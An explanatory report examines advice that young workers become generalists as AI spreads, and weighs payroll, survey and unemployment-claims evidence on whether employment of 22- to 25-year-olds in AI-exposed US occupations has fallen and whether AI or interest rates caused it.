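# AI, early-career work and the case for being a generalist

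## What is being claimed about generalists, AI and young workers?

Generative AI, software that produces text, computer code and images on request, came into wide use after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Since then, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen in the US occupations where such software can do much of the work, and people who advise beginners have had to reconsider their advice. A decade ago the standard advice was to learn to code. One popular replacement is to become a generalist, which means developing competence in several fields rather than concentrating on one. Economists disagree about whether this is good advice, and the people who give it do not all mean the same thing by it.

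### The disagreement of summer 2026

In June 2026 the Financial Times interviewed Simon Johnson, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize. MIT's *Simon Johnson* (2026) lists the interview under the headline "Nobody needs as many white-collar workers as they used to". Johnson used his two daughters as examples. One is drawn to laboratory science, which needs human judgement and which AI is unlikely to take over. The other is more of a generalist, and Johnson thinks a technology as general as AI calls for people like her, "general-purpose nerds".

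*As AI creates more entrepreneurs and a skills mismatch* (Ma, 2026) quotes Johnson's description of such a person's week. The nerd masters the latest AI over the weekend, interviews people face to face on Monday and Tuesday, reads a fifty-year-old undigitised book on Wednesday, runs a podcast on Thursday and writes a one-page memo for the minister on Friday. Johnson contrasts the nerd with a research assistant who only looks up Brazilian stock market data and whom AI could easily replace. A month later, in *Nobel laureate Simon Johnson on the AI race and China's 'over-automation' problem*, Johnson told Wong (2026) that the routine tasks of early-career white-collar workers were "in the line of fire".

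In the same month, Ed Yardeni, an economist who writes for investors, described the opposite trend, in which companies "aggressively replace generalists with specialized talent". His evidence was a jump in US job openings, which Axios reported rose by 731,000 in April. Professional and business services, a broad category of white-collar work, accounted for 668,000 of the increase. Yet the hiring rate fell to 3.2%. Yardeni suggested that the openings AI creates are too specialised for employers to fill. He also pointed to employers asking for explicit AI fluency in three-quarters of tech job postings in June, up from 67% in March.

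This evidence only weakly supports a claim about specialists. The vacancy figures sort jobs by industry and employer size, not by how specialised they are, and employers may have had other reasons for posting many openings but making few hires that month, such as ordinary caution. A requirement that appears in three-quarters of tech postings also looks more like something everyone in the industry now has to know than a specialism.

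### The arguments for breadth

Economics writer Noah Smith makes the case for generalists at more length in *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses*, an essay in his newsletter, Noahpinion. He starts by observing that AI has so far taken over tasks without eliminating jobs. In Denmark, for instance, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found that employers had reorganised work around chatbots, but any effect on earnings and recorded hours was smaller than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch.

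AI's abilities are uneven, or "jagged". A system may do one task superbly and a neighbouring one badly, and the pattern keeps shifting. Smith writes that in 2025 a company could judge software engineers by how well they wrote code, but in 2026 it has to judge them by how well they check and maintain code that AI wrote. Those skills do not always go together. An employer who cannot tell which tasks will need a person next year cannot sensibly recruit for particular tasks. Smith concludes that companies will hire people to keep finding out what AI does badly and do that part themselves. His model is the Japanese salaryman, whom a company might move from personnel to accounting to product design. He limits the argument to jobs whose tasks an employer can easily divide between people, or between a person and a machine, and expects specialists to survive in other jobs.

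The last step in the argument is weak. Uncertainty about next year's tasks gives employers a reason to want adaptable staff, but they can also hire specialists on short contracts, retrain existing staff, or put off hiring. Smith concedes that the salaryman system may have contributed to Japan's low white-collar productivity, and that salaryman jobs have been declining for years.

AI is itself a generalist, which complicates the case for becoming one. Every, a technology newsletter, quotes the writer Nat Eliason, who calls being a generalist the worst professional mistake one can make now. He argues that everyone is gaining basic competence in every white-collar skill, and that within three to five years a personal "skill stack" will cost anybody $30 a month. If Eliason is right, a person who fills AI's gaps must know each field well enough to notice when the AI's work is wrong. Luis Garicano,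 an economist whose theory of jobs Smith borrows, gives young people different advice. In Silicon Continent's *A New Year’s letter to a young person*, he tells them to "take the messy job". This advice is about which work to choose and doesn't address how many fields to learn.

In *AI Rewards Generalists Who Can Build New Skills*, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist whose company, DeepLearning.AI, teaches AI skills, argues that AI broadens jobs by making some tasks cheaper. As coding gets cheaper, he says, demand grows for the work that goes with it, such as choosing a system's architecture or helping to decide what the product should do, and developers have time to take it on. He sees the same change in recruiting. Some companies employ one person to find candidates, another to schedule interviews and a third to run the hiring process. With much of the first two jobs automated, one recruiter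 can do all three. Ng expects these "full-stack" or "full-cycle" roles to lead to higher pay.

His evidence is what he has noticed around him, which he calls early signs. He also grants that some careers reward depth, such as that of a doctor who becomes expert in a single condition. The breadth he describes is modest. A recruiter who handles the whole hiring cycle does more of the tasks in recruiting but is still a recruiter. This is an increase in job breadth, the number of different tasks an employer puts into one job, and it can happen without the worker learning a second field.

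Scott H. Young, who writes about learning, makes the most cautious version of the claim. In *What's Still Worth Learning in a World With AI?*, Young (2025) writes that it is better to be a hardy dandelion than a hothouse orchid in a changing environment, because people with diverse interests and skills will be best placed to take advantage of change, while extreme specialists run a greater risk of extinction. He does not predict that generalists will earn more.

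### Tasks and exposure

All these writers treat a job as a bundle of tasks, each a unit of work that an employer can give to a person or a machine. The usual measure of which jobs AI might change, called AI exposure, is also based on tasks. It estimates how much of an occupation's work AI can do or speed up. The most widely cited scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which uses O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. Human raters and the AI model GPT-4 judged whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, would at least halve the time each task takes with no loss of quality. A task scores 1 if the language model alone would do that, 0.5 if it would take extra software built on top of the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, and tasks that O*NET calls core count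 double.

The purchasing assistant, an occupation invented for this example, has four tasks. Their scores follow the labels that Eloundou and colleagues gave each kind of work.

| Task | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise suppliers' documents | 2 (core) | 1 |
| Negotiate purchases | 2 (core) | 0.5 |
| Repair faulty goods found in inspection | 2 (core) | 0 |
| Book restaurants for visiting suppliers | 1 (supplementary) | 0.5 |

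The weighted sum is 2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0 + 1 × 0.5 = 3.5, and dividing by the total weight of 7 gives an exposure of 0.5. Counting only the tasks the model can do unaided gives 2/7, or 0.29, while counting the software-dependent tasks in full gives 5/7, or 0.71. Much of the score therefore depends on how much credit one gives to software that somebody still has to build.

Eloundou and colleagues do not distinguish between automation use, where AI does a task in the worker's place, and complementary use, where AI helps the worker do it. So a score of 0.5 also does not mean that half of all purchasing assistants will lose their jobs.

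In March 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tried to measure more closely how people actually use AI. Its "observed exposure" counts a task only if the 2023 scores rate it as feasible and the Anthropic Economic Index, the company's data on how people use Claude, contains enough work-related use for that task. Automation use counts in full and complementary use counts half, and the average weights each task by the time workers spend on it. Suppose the purchasing assistant spends a fifth of the week on summaries, and people hand those over to Claude entirely but use it for nothing else on the list. Observed exposure is then 0.2, or 0.1 if Claude only helps with the summaries.

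The gap between what AI could do and what people use it for is also large in real occupations. In computing and mathematics, language models could speed up 94% of the work, but Claude covered 33%. Computer programmers had the highest coverage of any occupation, at 75%. The coverage figures describe one company's customers, so they exclude use of other firms' models.

Exposure scores also depend heavily on the rater. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt by Yin and colleagues to repeat the 2023 exercise with three newer models as raters. Mean exposure differed 3.6-fold. The models' ratings differed most for supervisory jobs and for jobs that combine mental with physical work. This makes generalists harder to study, since mixed jobs are an obvious place to look for them.

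### Breadth is different from general skills

Exposure to AI is a characteristic of an occupation. A worker has skill breadth if they are competent in several fields or kinds of task. General skills, such as communication, are useful in most jobs and are distinct from skill breadth.

Two invented graduates show the difference between being a generalist and having general skills. Ines has an accounting degree and has spent two summers in one firm's audit department. She is a specialist, but her general skills are strong, as she writes clearly and runs a good meeting. Karl studied biology, taught himself enough programming to look after a laboratory's database, and kept the books of a small theatre. That makes him a generalist, though his emails are hard to follow and he is poor in groups. If AI takes over routine audit checks, Karl has other fields to turn to, while Ines doesn't yet. But his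 knowledge of three fields would be little help to an employer who needs somebody to explain the accounts to a nervous client.

People who write about generalists often fail to distinguish between the two. Wharton and Accenture's *The Skills Mismatch Economy* (2026) lists an "oversupply of generalists" among its main findings, by which it means people who list communication, leadership and problem-solving on their profiles while employers look for specialised skills. Wharton Magazine suggests on this basis that advice to generalise one's profile may be outdated. By that standard, Ines is part of the oversupply if she puts teamwork at the top of her profile, and Karl, with his three fields, may not be. The finding concerns how people present themselves and has little bearing on the person Johnson describes, even though it sounds like strong support for Yardeni, especially since the underlying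 index tracks more than 150 million US worker profiles and 100 million job postings, according to Fortune (2026).

Advocates of breadth also blur the line between breadth and general skills. Young titles his advice as learning "more general skills", doubts that anyone can teach problem-solving or critical thinking without subject knowledge, and ends by recommending diverse skills. Johnson's nerd has both breadth and the ability to talk to people and listen. MIT News also quotes Johnson on MIT's efforts to develop critical thinking, which is a general skill.

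General skills don't all protect workers from AI either. Eloundou and colleagues compared their exposure scores with the skills each occupation requires and found that exposure was lower in occupations that rely more on critical thinking and higher in those that rely more on writing.

### Four claims that can be tested separately

The advice to become a generalist contains four claims, and each could be true while the others are false.

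One claim is that broadly skilled workers earn more than otherwise similar specialists, a difference called the generalist premium. The workers compared must be otherwise similar because able people may pick up more fields and would have earned well anyway. The claim is wrong if, among workers with the same education, experience and ability, generalists earn no more than specialists.

A different claim is that the return to breadth is rising because of AI. Smith's and Ng's arguments both depend on this claim because they are about what AI changes. It can be true even if generalists still earn less than specialists, as long as the gap is closing. It would count against the claim if the return to breadth had not changed since 2022, had risen just as fast in occupations that AI barely affects, or had already been rising at the same rate before ChatGPT appeared.

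Young claims that breadth makes a large loss less likely. A person might reasonably accept lower average pay in exchange, as people pay for insurance. The claim can be tested on people whose main task AI takes over. If the generalists among them lose as much income as the specialists and stay out of work as long, breadth has not protected them. This could easily happen where AI affects several of a person's fields at once. Language models speed up both Karl's programming and his bookkeeping, for example.

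The claim that matters most to a 22-year-old is that being a generalist helps a beginner get hired. Johnson comes closest to making this claim when he recommends that executives who feel overwhelmed by AI hire a general-purpose nerd. The claim would be weaker if employers interviewed specialist graduates at least as often as equally good generalists, or if most of the generalist jobs they advertised required years of experience.

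Smith and Ng could both be right about generalists and still have little to offer someone looking for a first job. Smith writes that a generalist's value comes to depend on knowing people inside the company and how its systems work, so long-serving generalists become more valuable than newcomers. He sees the current US labour market, in which workers stay in their jobs and companies keep them instead of hiring, as a hint that this is already happening. Ng describes the broad roles as work that used to come with seniority.

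## Has employment of young workers fallen in jobs exposed to AI?

The most detailed evidence on early-career employment comes from the payroll records of ADP, the largest US payroll company, whose clients employ more than 26 million people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), tracks a sample of these records month by month, by age and occupation. It found that by June 2026, employment of 22 to 25 year-olds in AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in less exposed occupations.

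Employment of young workers in exposed jobs has clearly fallen at the firms in this sample. Several other sources also find that it has weakened, but their estimates of the gap range from about the same size as in this sample to barely detectable.

### How the payroll study works

The study tracks the same firms in every month from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms employ between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers under 70 each month. Keeping the set of firms fixed prevents ADP's gains and losses of clients from looking like changes in employment, but it excludes every firm that opened or closed during those years. Job titles are missing for about 30% of the sample, so where possible the economists fill in the same worker's occupation from another month.

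They rank occupations by the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues and divide the ranking into fifths. Chandar (2026), in *AI and Labor Market Trends*, lists proofreaders, computer programmers and interpreters among the most exposed jobs, and riggers, power-line installers and bus mechanics among the least exposed.

Each fifth contains the same number of occupations, but the number of workers varies widely. In the similar sample used for Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), 38.3% of workers were in the most exposed fifth in November 2022 and 6.4% were in the least exposed. About 57% of the 22- to 25-year-olds in the payroll study worked in the two most exposed fifths, so "AI-exposed" describes most of the jobs that young people had at these firms, including a lot of ordinary office work.

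### What the 19% means

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22 to 25 year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the rest.

This is a shortfall against a comparison group, and it is larger than the number of jobs lost. If the exposed occupations had started with 1,000 young workers in 2022, they would now have 890. If they had kept pace with the less exposed occupations, they would have 1,100. The shortfall is 210 jobs, or 19% of 1,100. Of those, 110 were lost after 2022 and the other 100 were never added. If employment in the exposed occupations had stayed at 1,000, the shortfall would still have been 9%.

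The figure therefore depends heavily on the comparison group, because it rests on the assumption that employment in exposed occupations would otherwise have grown by 10% too. It also counts some people twice. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and becomes a home health aide instead lowers employment in the exposed group and raises it in the comparison group, although the number of young people in work hasn't changed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in how often workers switched between exposure groups, but someone who never got a first job in an exposed occupation wouldn't appear in that check.

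Total employment of 22 to 25 year-olds in the panel fell by only 1.9%. The decline in exposed occupations reduced it by about 6 percentage points, but growth elsewhere offset most of that. Over the same period, employment at all ages rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth. Overall employment can grow despite a large fall among beginners because they are a small part of the workforce. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of jobs in the Digital Economy Lab's sample, and those in the two most exposed fifths held roughly 4%. If 11% of those jobs disappear, total employment falls by about half a percent, which a few months of ordinary growth would offset.

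### Older workers in the same occupations

Employment grew in every older age group in the panel, and grew fastest, by 11%, among workers aged 35 to 40. In the two most exposed fifths of occupations, employment of 35 to 49 year-olds rose by about 10%, so employers still wanted workers in those occupations.

The economists also ran a regression for each age group, comparing employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations with growth in the least exposed fifth. For 22 to 25 year-olds the difference was about 18 percentage points. For 26 to 30 year-olds it was about 5 points and not statistically significant, although in a larger panel of firms, followed only since 2021, it was 7 points and significant. Above 30 the differences were small in both panels. The same change may therefore have affected people over 25 who were a few years into their careers, but less strongly.

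Early-career employment still rose in about 30% of occupations in the most exposed fifth, compared with about 60% in the least exposed fifth. Employment has fallen sharply among young software developers and customer service representatives, while Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* shows employment of home health aides growing faster among 22 to 25 year-olds than in any other age group. Leaving out computer occupations hardly changes the overall result, so it is not confined to technology. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 21% in the West but only 7% in the South.

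### Fewer hires, with little change in pay

A group of 22 to 25 year-old workers can shrink without anyone losing a job if firms hire fewer people to replace those who turn 26 or move to other employers. To see whether this had happened, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared each firm's workers from one month to the next, counting each new worker as a hire and each worker no longer there as a separation. They totaled hires and separations over twelve months and divided each total by the number of workers a year earlier.

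Hiring and separation rates have both fallen since 2022 at all ages and levels of exposure, which economists call a "low hire, low fire" labour market. Separation rates fell at least as much for young workers in the most exposed occupations as for those in the least exposed. If companies had been dismissing growing numbers of young people from exposed jobs, separations there should have risen, but the gap opened in hiring instead. In California, however, Hyman and colleagues found signs of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

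So far, the change in employment has mostly hurt people trying to enter these occupations. This makes the claim that breadth helps beginners get hired especially important, and it limits what we can learn from people who already have jobs.

Pay has changed much less than employment. The economists found that base salaries grew at similar rates across age groups and levels of exposure. But when a firm stops hiring juniors, who are paid less, its average pay rises even if nobody gets a raise. The economists therefore looked separately at people who stayed with the same firm and at new hires. Among those who stayed, pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, but this was not specific to young workers. Starting pay for young hires was not clearly related to exposure.

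One possible reason is that employers are slow to adjust wages, including the wages they offer new staff. Another is that the change is in forms of pay that ADP's measure of base salary excludes, such as bonuses, overtime, commissions, tips and shares. These matter most in well-paid occupations, which are also the most exposed to AI. In either case, stable salaries don't show that beginners are doing well, because people who aren't hired have no salary to record. A comparison of what generalists and specialists earn would also leave those people out.

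### Why the headline went from 13% to 16% to 19%

The first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, released in August 2025, reported a relative decline of 13%. The version released three months later (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reported 16%, and the latest version reports 19%. These figures do not measure the same thing, so they do not show a steady worsening.

The 13% and 16% came from regressions that adjust for shocks to individual firms by comparing exposed and less exposed jobs within each firm. This way, a company that cuts all kinds of jobs doesn't count as evidence about exposed jobs in particular. The 19% is the unadjusted comparison worked through above. The same calculation gives a shortfall of 15% for July 2025, so the shortfall grew by 4 points in eleven months.

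The adjusted estimates have become less reliable. For the 2026 version, the economists improved how they match ADP's occupation codes to exposure scores and filled in missing occupations. Under the August 2025 rules for including firms, the estimated decline in the most exposed fifth shrank from about 11% to about 5%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimated decline in the next most exposed fifth rose slightly, from about 10% to about 12%. Under looser rules that keep more firms, the declines are about 7% and 11%, and both are statistically significant.

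In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary published with the revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge that this sensitivity raises legitimate questions about AI's role and about how far the results apply outside the sample. The unadjusted gap was also already widening before ChatGPT, and it shrinks by about half after adjusting for education. These problems mainly weaken the claim that AI caused the fall in young people's employment in exposed jobs at these firms. The fall itself was measured by counting workers and does not depend on the regressions.

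### The figures since June 2026

The Stanford group and ADP now update the figures monthly. Richardson, ADP's chief economist, reported in *Canaries Dashboard* that employment of 22 to 25 year-olds in highly exposed jobs was 4.3% lower in June 2026 than a year earlier. Richardson put the annual fall in July at 3% and said it was the 34th consecutive month of contraction. The July fall for 26 to 30 year-olds in such jobs was 2.1%. Employment of 22 to 25 year-olds in the least exposed jobs was flat in both months.

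The gap is still widening, but apparently more slowly. Stanford Digital Economy Lab calculated that from November 2022 to the spring of 2026, employment of young workers shrank by 3.8% a year in the most exposed occupations and grew by 2.0% a year in the least exposed, a difference of almost 6 percentage points a year. In the year to July, the difference was about 3 points. Much of the slowdown came from the least exposed occupations, where employment had stopped growing. The change from June to July suggests that a single month's figure could easily be misleading.

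According to the dashboard's October 2026 update, employment in the most exposed fifth fell over the past year by 5.4% for young women and 3.1% for young men. In the least exposed fifth, it grew by 1.1% for young men but fell by 3.6% for young women. Exposure to AI is unlikely to explain that fall, since these are the jobs AI can do least to change. But the least exposed fifth employs few people, so its growth rates may be erratic.

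### Other evidence

Government records provide the best support from outside ADP. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) uses the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which the US Census Bureau compiles from records linking employers to their employees. These records identify a worker's industry but not their occupation, so Tucker ranks combinations of industry and state by AI exposure. After statistical adjustment, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed fifth fell by 12% over the ten quarters following ChatGPT's release. It was stable in less exposed industries.

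That is not far from the 15% shortfall in the ADP panel in July 2025, around the end of the same period. An exposed industry also employs people in unexposed jobs, such as security guards at a bank, so one might have expected a weaker pattern in the industry figures. Like the payroll study, Tucker attributes most of the decline to fewer hires. He also finds that young workers' earnings grew only slightly more slowly in exposed industries than elsewhere.

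The rate of hiring in these industries had largely recovered by early 2025, but a hiring rate can recover even when fewer young people are being hired. If an industry with 100 young workers hires 40 a year, then shrinks to 88 young workers and hires 35, its hiring rate is about 40% both times, but there are five fewer openings for beginners. Tucker attributes the recovery to the smaller number of young people employed.

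Household surveys are less informative about young workers in a single occupation. The Current Population Survey, the source of the official US unemployment rate, covers about 60,000 households a month, but in a typical month it includes only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25. Estimates for groups this small often jump by 20% or more from one month to the next. When researchers find no effect on young workers in this survey, there may be none, or the sample may be too small to detect it.

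Anthropic's March 2026 study, which introduced observed exposure, used the survey to look at people starting jobs. The rate at which 22- to 25-year-olds entered exposed occupations was about 14% lower after ChatGPT's release, with no similar fall among workers over 25. This result agrees with the payroll study on the age group affected and the importance of hiring, but it was barely statistically significant, so it adds little confidence about the size of the decline.

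The Budget Lab at Yale, which also uses the survey, found little relationship between AI exposure and changes in aggregate employment. Johnston and Makridis, using US data through 2024, found that employment had risen in more exposed sectors. These results concern total employment, which has also grown in the ADP panel, so they are consistent with the payroll study, although people sometimes cite them against it.

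*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu used the survey for June, July and August 2026 because graduates enter the labour market in summer and this might be the first year with enough AI in workplaces to matter. Unemployment figures leave out discouraged people who may have stopped looking for work, so they also counted those who said they wanted a job. This raised the unemployment rate by nearly 2 percentage points, but the rise relative to the comparison groups was still not significant.

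This counts against the idea that AI is putting large numbers of graduates out of work. But employment in exposed occupations could still have fallen, because a graduate who wanted to be an analyst and works in a shop counts as employed in the unemployment figures.

Humlum and Vestergaard, whose Danish research found little effect on overall earnings and hours, found the same divergence between younger and older workers in Denmark as in the United States, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab. In their data, however, the changes at a firm were unrelated to whether it encouraged its staff to use AI.

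### Why the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys

The American Community Survey, a much larger annual survey by the Census Bureau, provides the most direct check on the payroll study. In the ADP panel, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew 13.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. In the survey, the gap was 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error. Restricting the survey to full-time employees, to match ADP's sample, barely changes the result.

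Brynjolfsson and colleagues break both sources down by sector. The table gives the percentage change in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds from 2022 to 2024.

| Sector | Least exposed fifth, survey | Least exposed fifth, ADP | Most exposed fifth, survey | Most exposed fifth, ADP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | +13.3 | +17.0 | −8.0 | −6.1 |
| Goods-producing industries | −3.5 | +11.3 | +2.2 | +7.5 |
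| Trade, transport and utilities | −0.6 | +15.1 | −5.5 | +4.1 |
| Education, health and public administration | −11.9 | +14.6 | +12.6 | +7.3 |
| Leisure and other services | +7.4 | +12.5 | +6.0 | +4.5 |

In professional, information and financial services, where many graduates look for office work, the gap is 21 points in the survey and 23 in ADP's records, so the decline there does not seem to be peculiar to ADP's clients. These industries make up 34% of the employment of young workers in the ADP panel but only 22% in the survey, which raises ADP's overall gap. By a rough calculation, giving each sector its national weight would reduce that gap by only about 2 points.

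The survey and ADP's data disagree most in education, health and public administration. In the survey, employment of young workers in this sector fell in the least exposed jobs and rose in the most exposed, the reverse of ADP's pattern. Part of the disagreement may arise because the Census Bureau changed its population estimates for 2024, mainly to improve its count of migrants, which altered how many people each respondent represents. If each respondent counts equally, employment in the sector's least exposed jobs rises by about 5% instead of falling by 12%. The survey's overall gap then roughly doubles, to between 4 and 5 points, which is still far below ADP's.

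Most of the remaining difference between the two sources is in the least exposed fifth of jobs. Young employment in these jobs grew by at least 11% in every sector in ADP's records, but was flat overall in the survey of full-time employees. The sources are much closer for the most exposed fifth, where employment fell by about 2% in the survey and the sector figures imply a change of between −2% and +4% in the ADP panel. Up to 2024, the gap between more and less exposed jobs was large in ADP's records mainly because young employment in less exposed jobs grew so much at these firms.

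The make-up of the panel may help explain this. It includes only firms that survived from 2021 to 2026, and larger firms are overrepresented. ADP Research notes that businesses that use ADP for payroll tend to grow faster than businesses in general. Almost half of the 19% shortfall consists of growth that the exposed occupations missed, so the figure overstates the national shortfall if less exposed jobs grew unusually fast at these firms.

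The fixed panel could also exaggerate the decline in exposed jobs because it leaves out new companies. A young programmer who joins a start-up founded in 2024 has a job but isn't counted in ADP's panel. Applications to start new businesses have been well above their pre-pandemic level. But recent research suggests that start-ups built around AI employ fewer and more senior people, so it is uncertain how many of the young workers missing from the panel they have hired.

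## Is AI the cause of the fall?

The advice to become a generalist assumes that AI caused the fall in young people's employment in exposed jobs. If the cause were high interest rates or remote work, the fall would not be much of a reason to learn a second field. In the first case, beginners could wait for the jobs to return, and in the second, they would do better to find an employer whose experienced staff come to the office.

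Critics of the payroll study offered other explanations as soon as it appeared. Fortune (2026) lists interest rates, overhiring by technology companies, distortions from remote work and noise left over from the pandemic. The Stanford economists describe their results as facts about employment, not estimates of AI's effect, but they have tested several of these alternatives.

They did this by adding controls to their regressions, which compare 22- to 25-year-olds in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. To control for remote work, for example, they sorted occupations into fifths by how often job adverts offer it. In effect, they compared more and less exposed occupations that offer similar amounts of remote work. If remote work were the cause, most of the gap should disappear.

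The table gives the gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found, in percentage points. The standard error, in brackets, measures the uncertainty of each estimate. An estimate smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

| Characteristic held constant | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 (3.6) | −19.3 (3.3) |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 (4.1) | −17.4 (3.8) |
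| Remote work | −15.2 (4.6) | −18.5 (4.7) |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 (5.3) | −5.9 (7.5) |
| All three | −8.0 (5.7) | −5.1 (7.5) |

With all three controls, the estimated gap is −8.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −19 to about +3. That range includes both the full original gap and zero, so the estimate does not show that the gap is zero. A control also works only if it measures the rival cause well, and much of the dispute is about whether these controls do.

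### Higher interest rates

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates sharply in March 2022. In *Looking for the Ladder*, the Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue that this explains the fall better than AI does. Using job adverts collected by the data company Lightcast, they found that vacancies in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, well before ChatGPT was released. About 38% of workers in that fifth are in information, finance and insurance, or professional and technical services, which the economists consider especially sensitive to borrowing costs. In the least exposed fifth, the share is less than 2%. They also point out that adverts for exposed jobs fell more than others in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the reason.

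At their suggestion, the Stanford group tested the idea using estimates by Zens and colleagues of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to interest rates. On average, occupations more exposed to AI were less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for instance, is very sensitive to interest rates and barely exposed to AI. The gap was almost unchanged when the group controlled for this sensitivity, and it appeared in both high-sensitivity and low-sensitivity occupations.

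That test relies on estimates from Zens and colleagues, which use data from before 2020, mostly reflect industries that produce goods, and do not distinguish young workers from older ones. If the rate rises of 2022 hit software companies and consultancies unusually hard, the test would miss it. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, tried their own measure, but it predicted employment poorly and in the wrong direction, so they could not rule out interest rates either.

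The better argument against interest rates as the cause is that they stopped rising and then fell, while the gap in the payroll data kept widening until mid-2026. Higher rates can take a year or two to affect hiring, but it is harder to see why their effect on young workers in jobs exposed to AI would still be growing after four years.

### A hiring slowdown that hits entrants hardest

Fortune reports that Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo blames the low-hire, low-fire labour market for entry-level workers' difficulties. Iscenko and Curto Millet use arithmetic to show that a general slowdown can look like a problem specific to the young even if employers treat all ages alike.

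If employers in an occupation with 100 workers of each age from 22 to 65 hired and dismissed nobody for a year, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 would fall by 25%, from 400 to 300. The 100 workers who were 25 would turn 26, and no new 22-year-olds would replace them. Each older group would stay the same size, because it would gain as many people from the group below as it lost to the group above.

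This explains why a slowdown would show up among the youngest, but not why it would be worse in exposed occupations. For that, hiring must have slowed more in those occupations for some other reason, such as interest rates. Exposed jobs do depend more on people hired at 22 or later, because more of them require a degree. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds, where exposed and unexposed jobs differ less in how much they depend on new hires.

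A general slowdown should also reduce the hiring of experienced people. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that adverts for junior and senior roles in the most exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel, which supports their case. But in *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) found a clear shift towards experienced workers in 243 million hires, taken mostly from online CVs in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. Entry-level hiring since 2023 was 14% to 29% below its earlier average, depending on the country, while senior hiring was 5% to 21% above it. Adverts are only an indirect guide to whom employers hire, so the figures on hires deserve more weight here.

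Meng and Chen checked whether young workers had lost ground in the same industries in earlier downturns. They used the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, the government records behind Tucker's study, and ranked industries by today's AI exposure scores. For each period they compared employment growth in exposed industries with growth in other industries, first for 22- to 24-year-olds and then for 35- to 44-year-olds. The difference between these two gaps shows how much worse the young did. The table gives changes in the logarithm of employment, which are close to percentage changes when small.

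| Change in log employment | 2001 recession and aftermath | 2008–09 recession and aftermath | Recent period, to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 22–24, exposed industries | −0.108 | −0.259 | −0.143 |
| Ages 22–24, other industries | +0.062 | −0.090 | +0.082 |
| Ages 35–44, exposed industries | −0.068 | −0.077 | +0.023 |
| Ages 35–44, other industries | −0.065 | −0.101 | +0.069 |
| Relative change among the young | −0.168 | −0.193 | −0.178 |

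In the recent period, the gap between exposed and other industries was −0.225 for young workers and −0.047 for older workers. The difference is −0.178, a relative fall of about 16% for young workers. They had relative falls of about this size twice before generative AI existed.

This time, however, employment of the older group in exposed industries did not fall, although the estimate of its growth is imprecise. The recent change is also well outside the usual range of −0.084 to +0.083 for periods without a recession between 2004 and 2019. Young workers in exposed industries have therefore had a recession-sized setback, while older workers in the same industries have not. AI could explain that, but so could anything else that affected those industries. When Meng and Chen randomly shuffled the exposure scores among industries in the same broad sector, they got a result as extreme as the real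 one about 12% of the time.

### Trends that began before ChatGPT

If AI caused the decline, exposed jobs should have started to deteriorate after employers began using it. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* that the deterioration began earlier. Economists use the term "pre-trend" for a difference that was already developing before the event under study.

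Frank and colleagues used monthly unemployment insurance claims up to October 2025 to estimate the risk of unemployment in 22 broad groups of occupations. Workers in occupations exposed to AI normally have a much lower risk than others. Their advantage began to shrink in early 2022 and had disappeared in some quarters from 2023 onwards, but the risk in exposed occupations levelled off after ChatGPT's release instead of rising faster. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot became publicly available earlier, in June 2022, but it can't explain why the risk also rose in office administration and legal work.

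The researchers then let exposed occupations respond differently from others to the Federal Reserve's interest rate. The effect of exposure after ChatGPT's release had looked large, but with this adjustment they found no significant additional effect. This result is less decisive than it sounds, because interest rates rose and stayed high during the same years AI spread, and a single national interest rate can easily pick up the effects of other changes at the time.

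Unemployment insurance claims come from people who have lost a job, but the fall in the payroll data came from weaker hiring. Frank and colleagues therefore also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onwards entered AI-exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates had, and the gap opened before ChatGPT was released. This is stronger evidence against AI as the original cause than the claims data, because it covers the people who have trouble getting hired.

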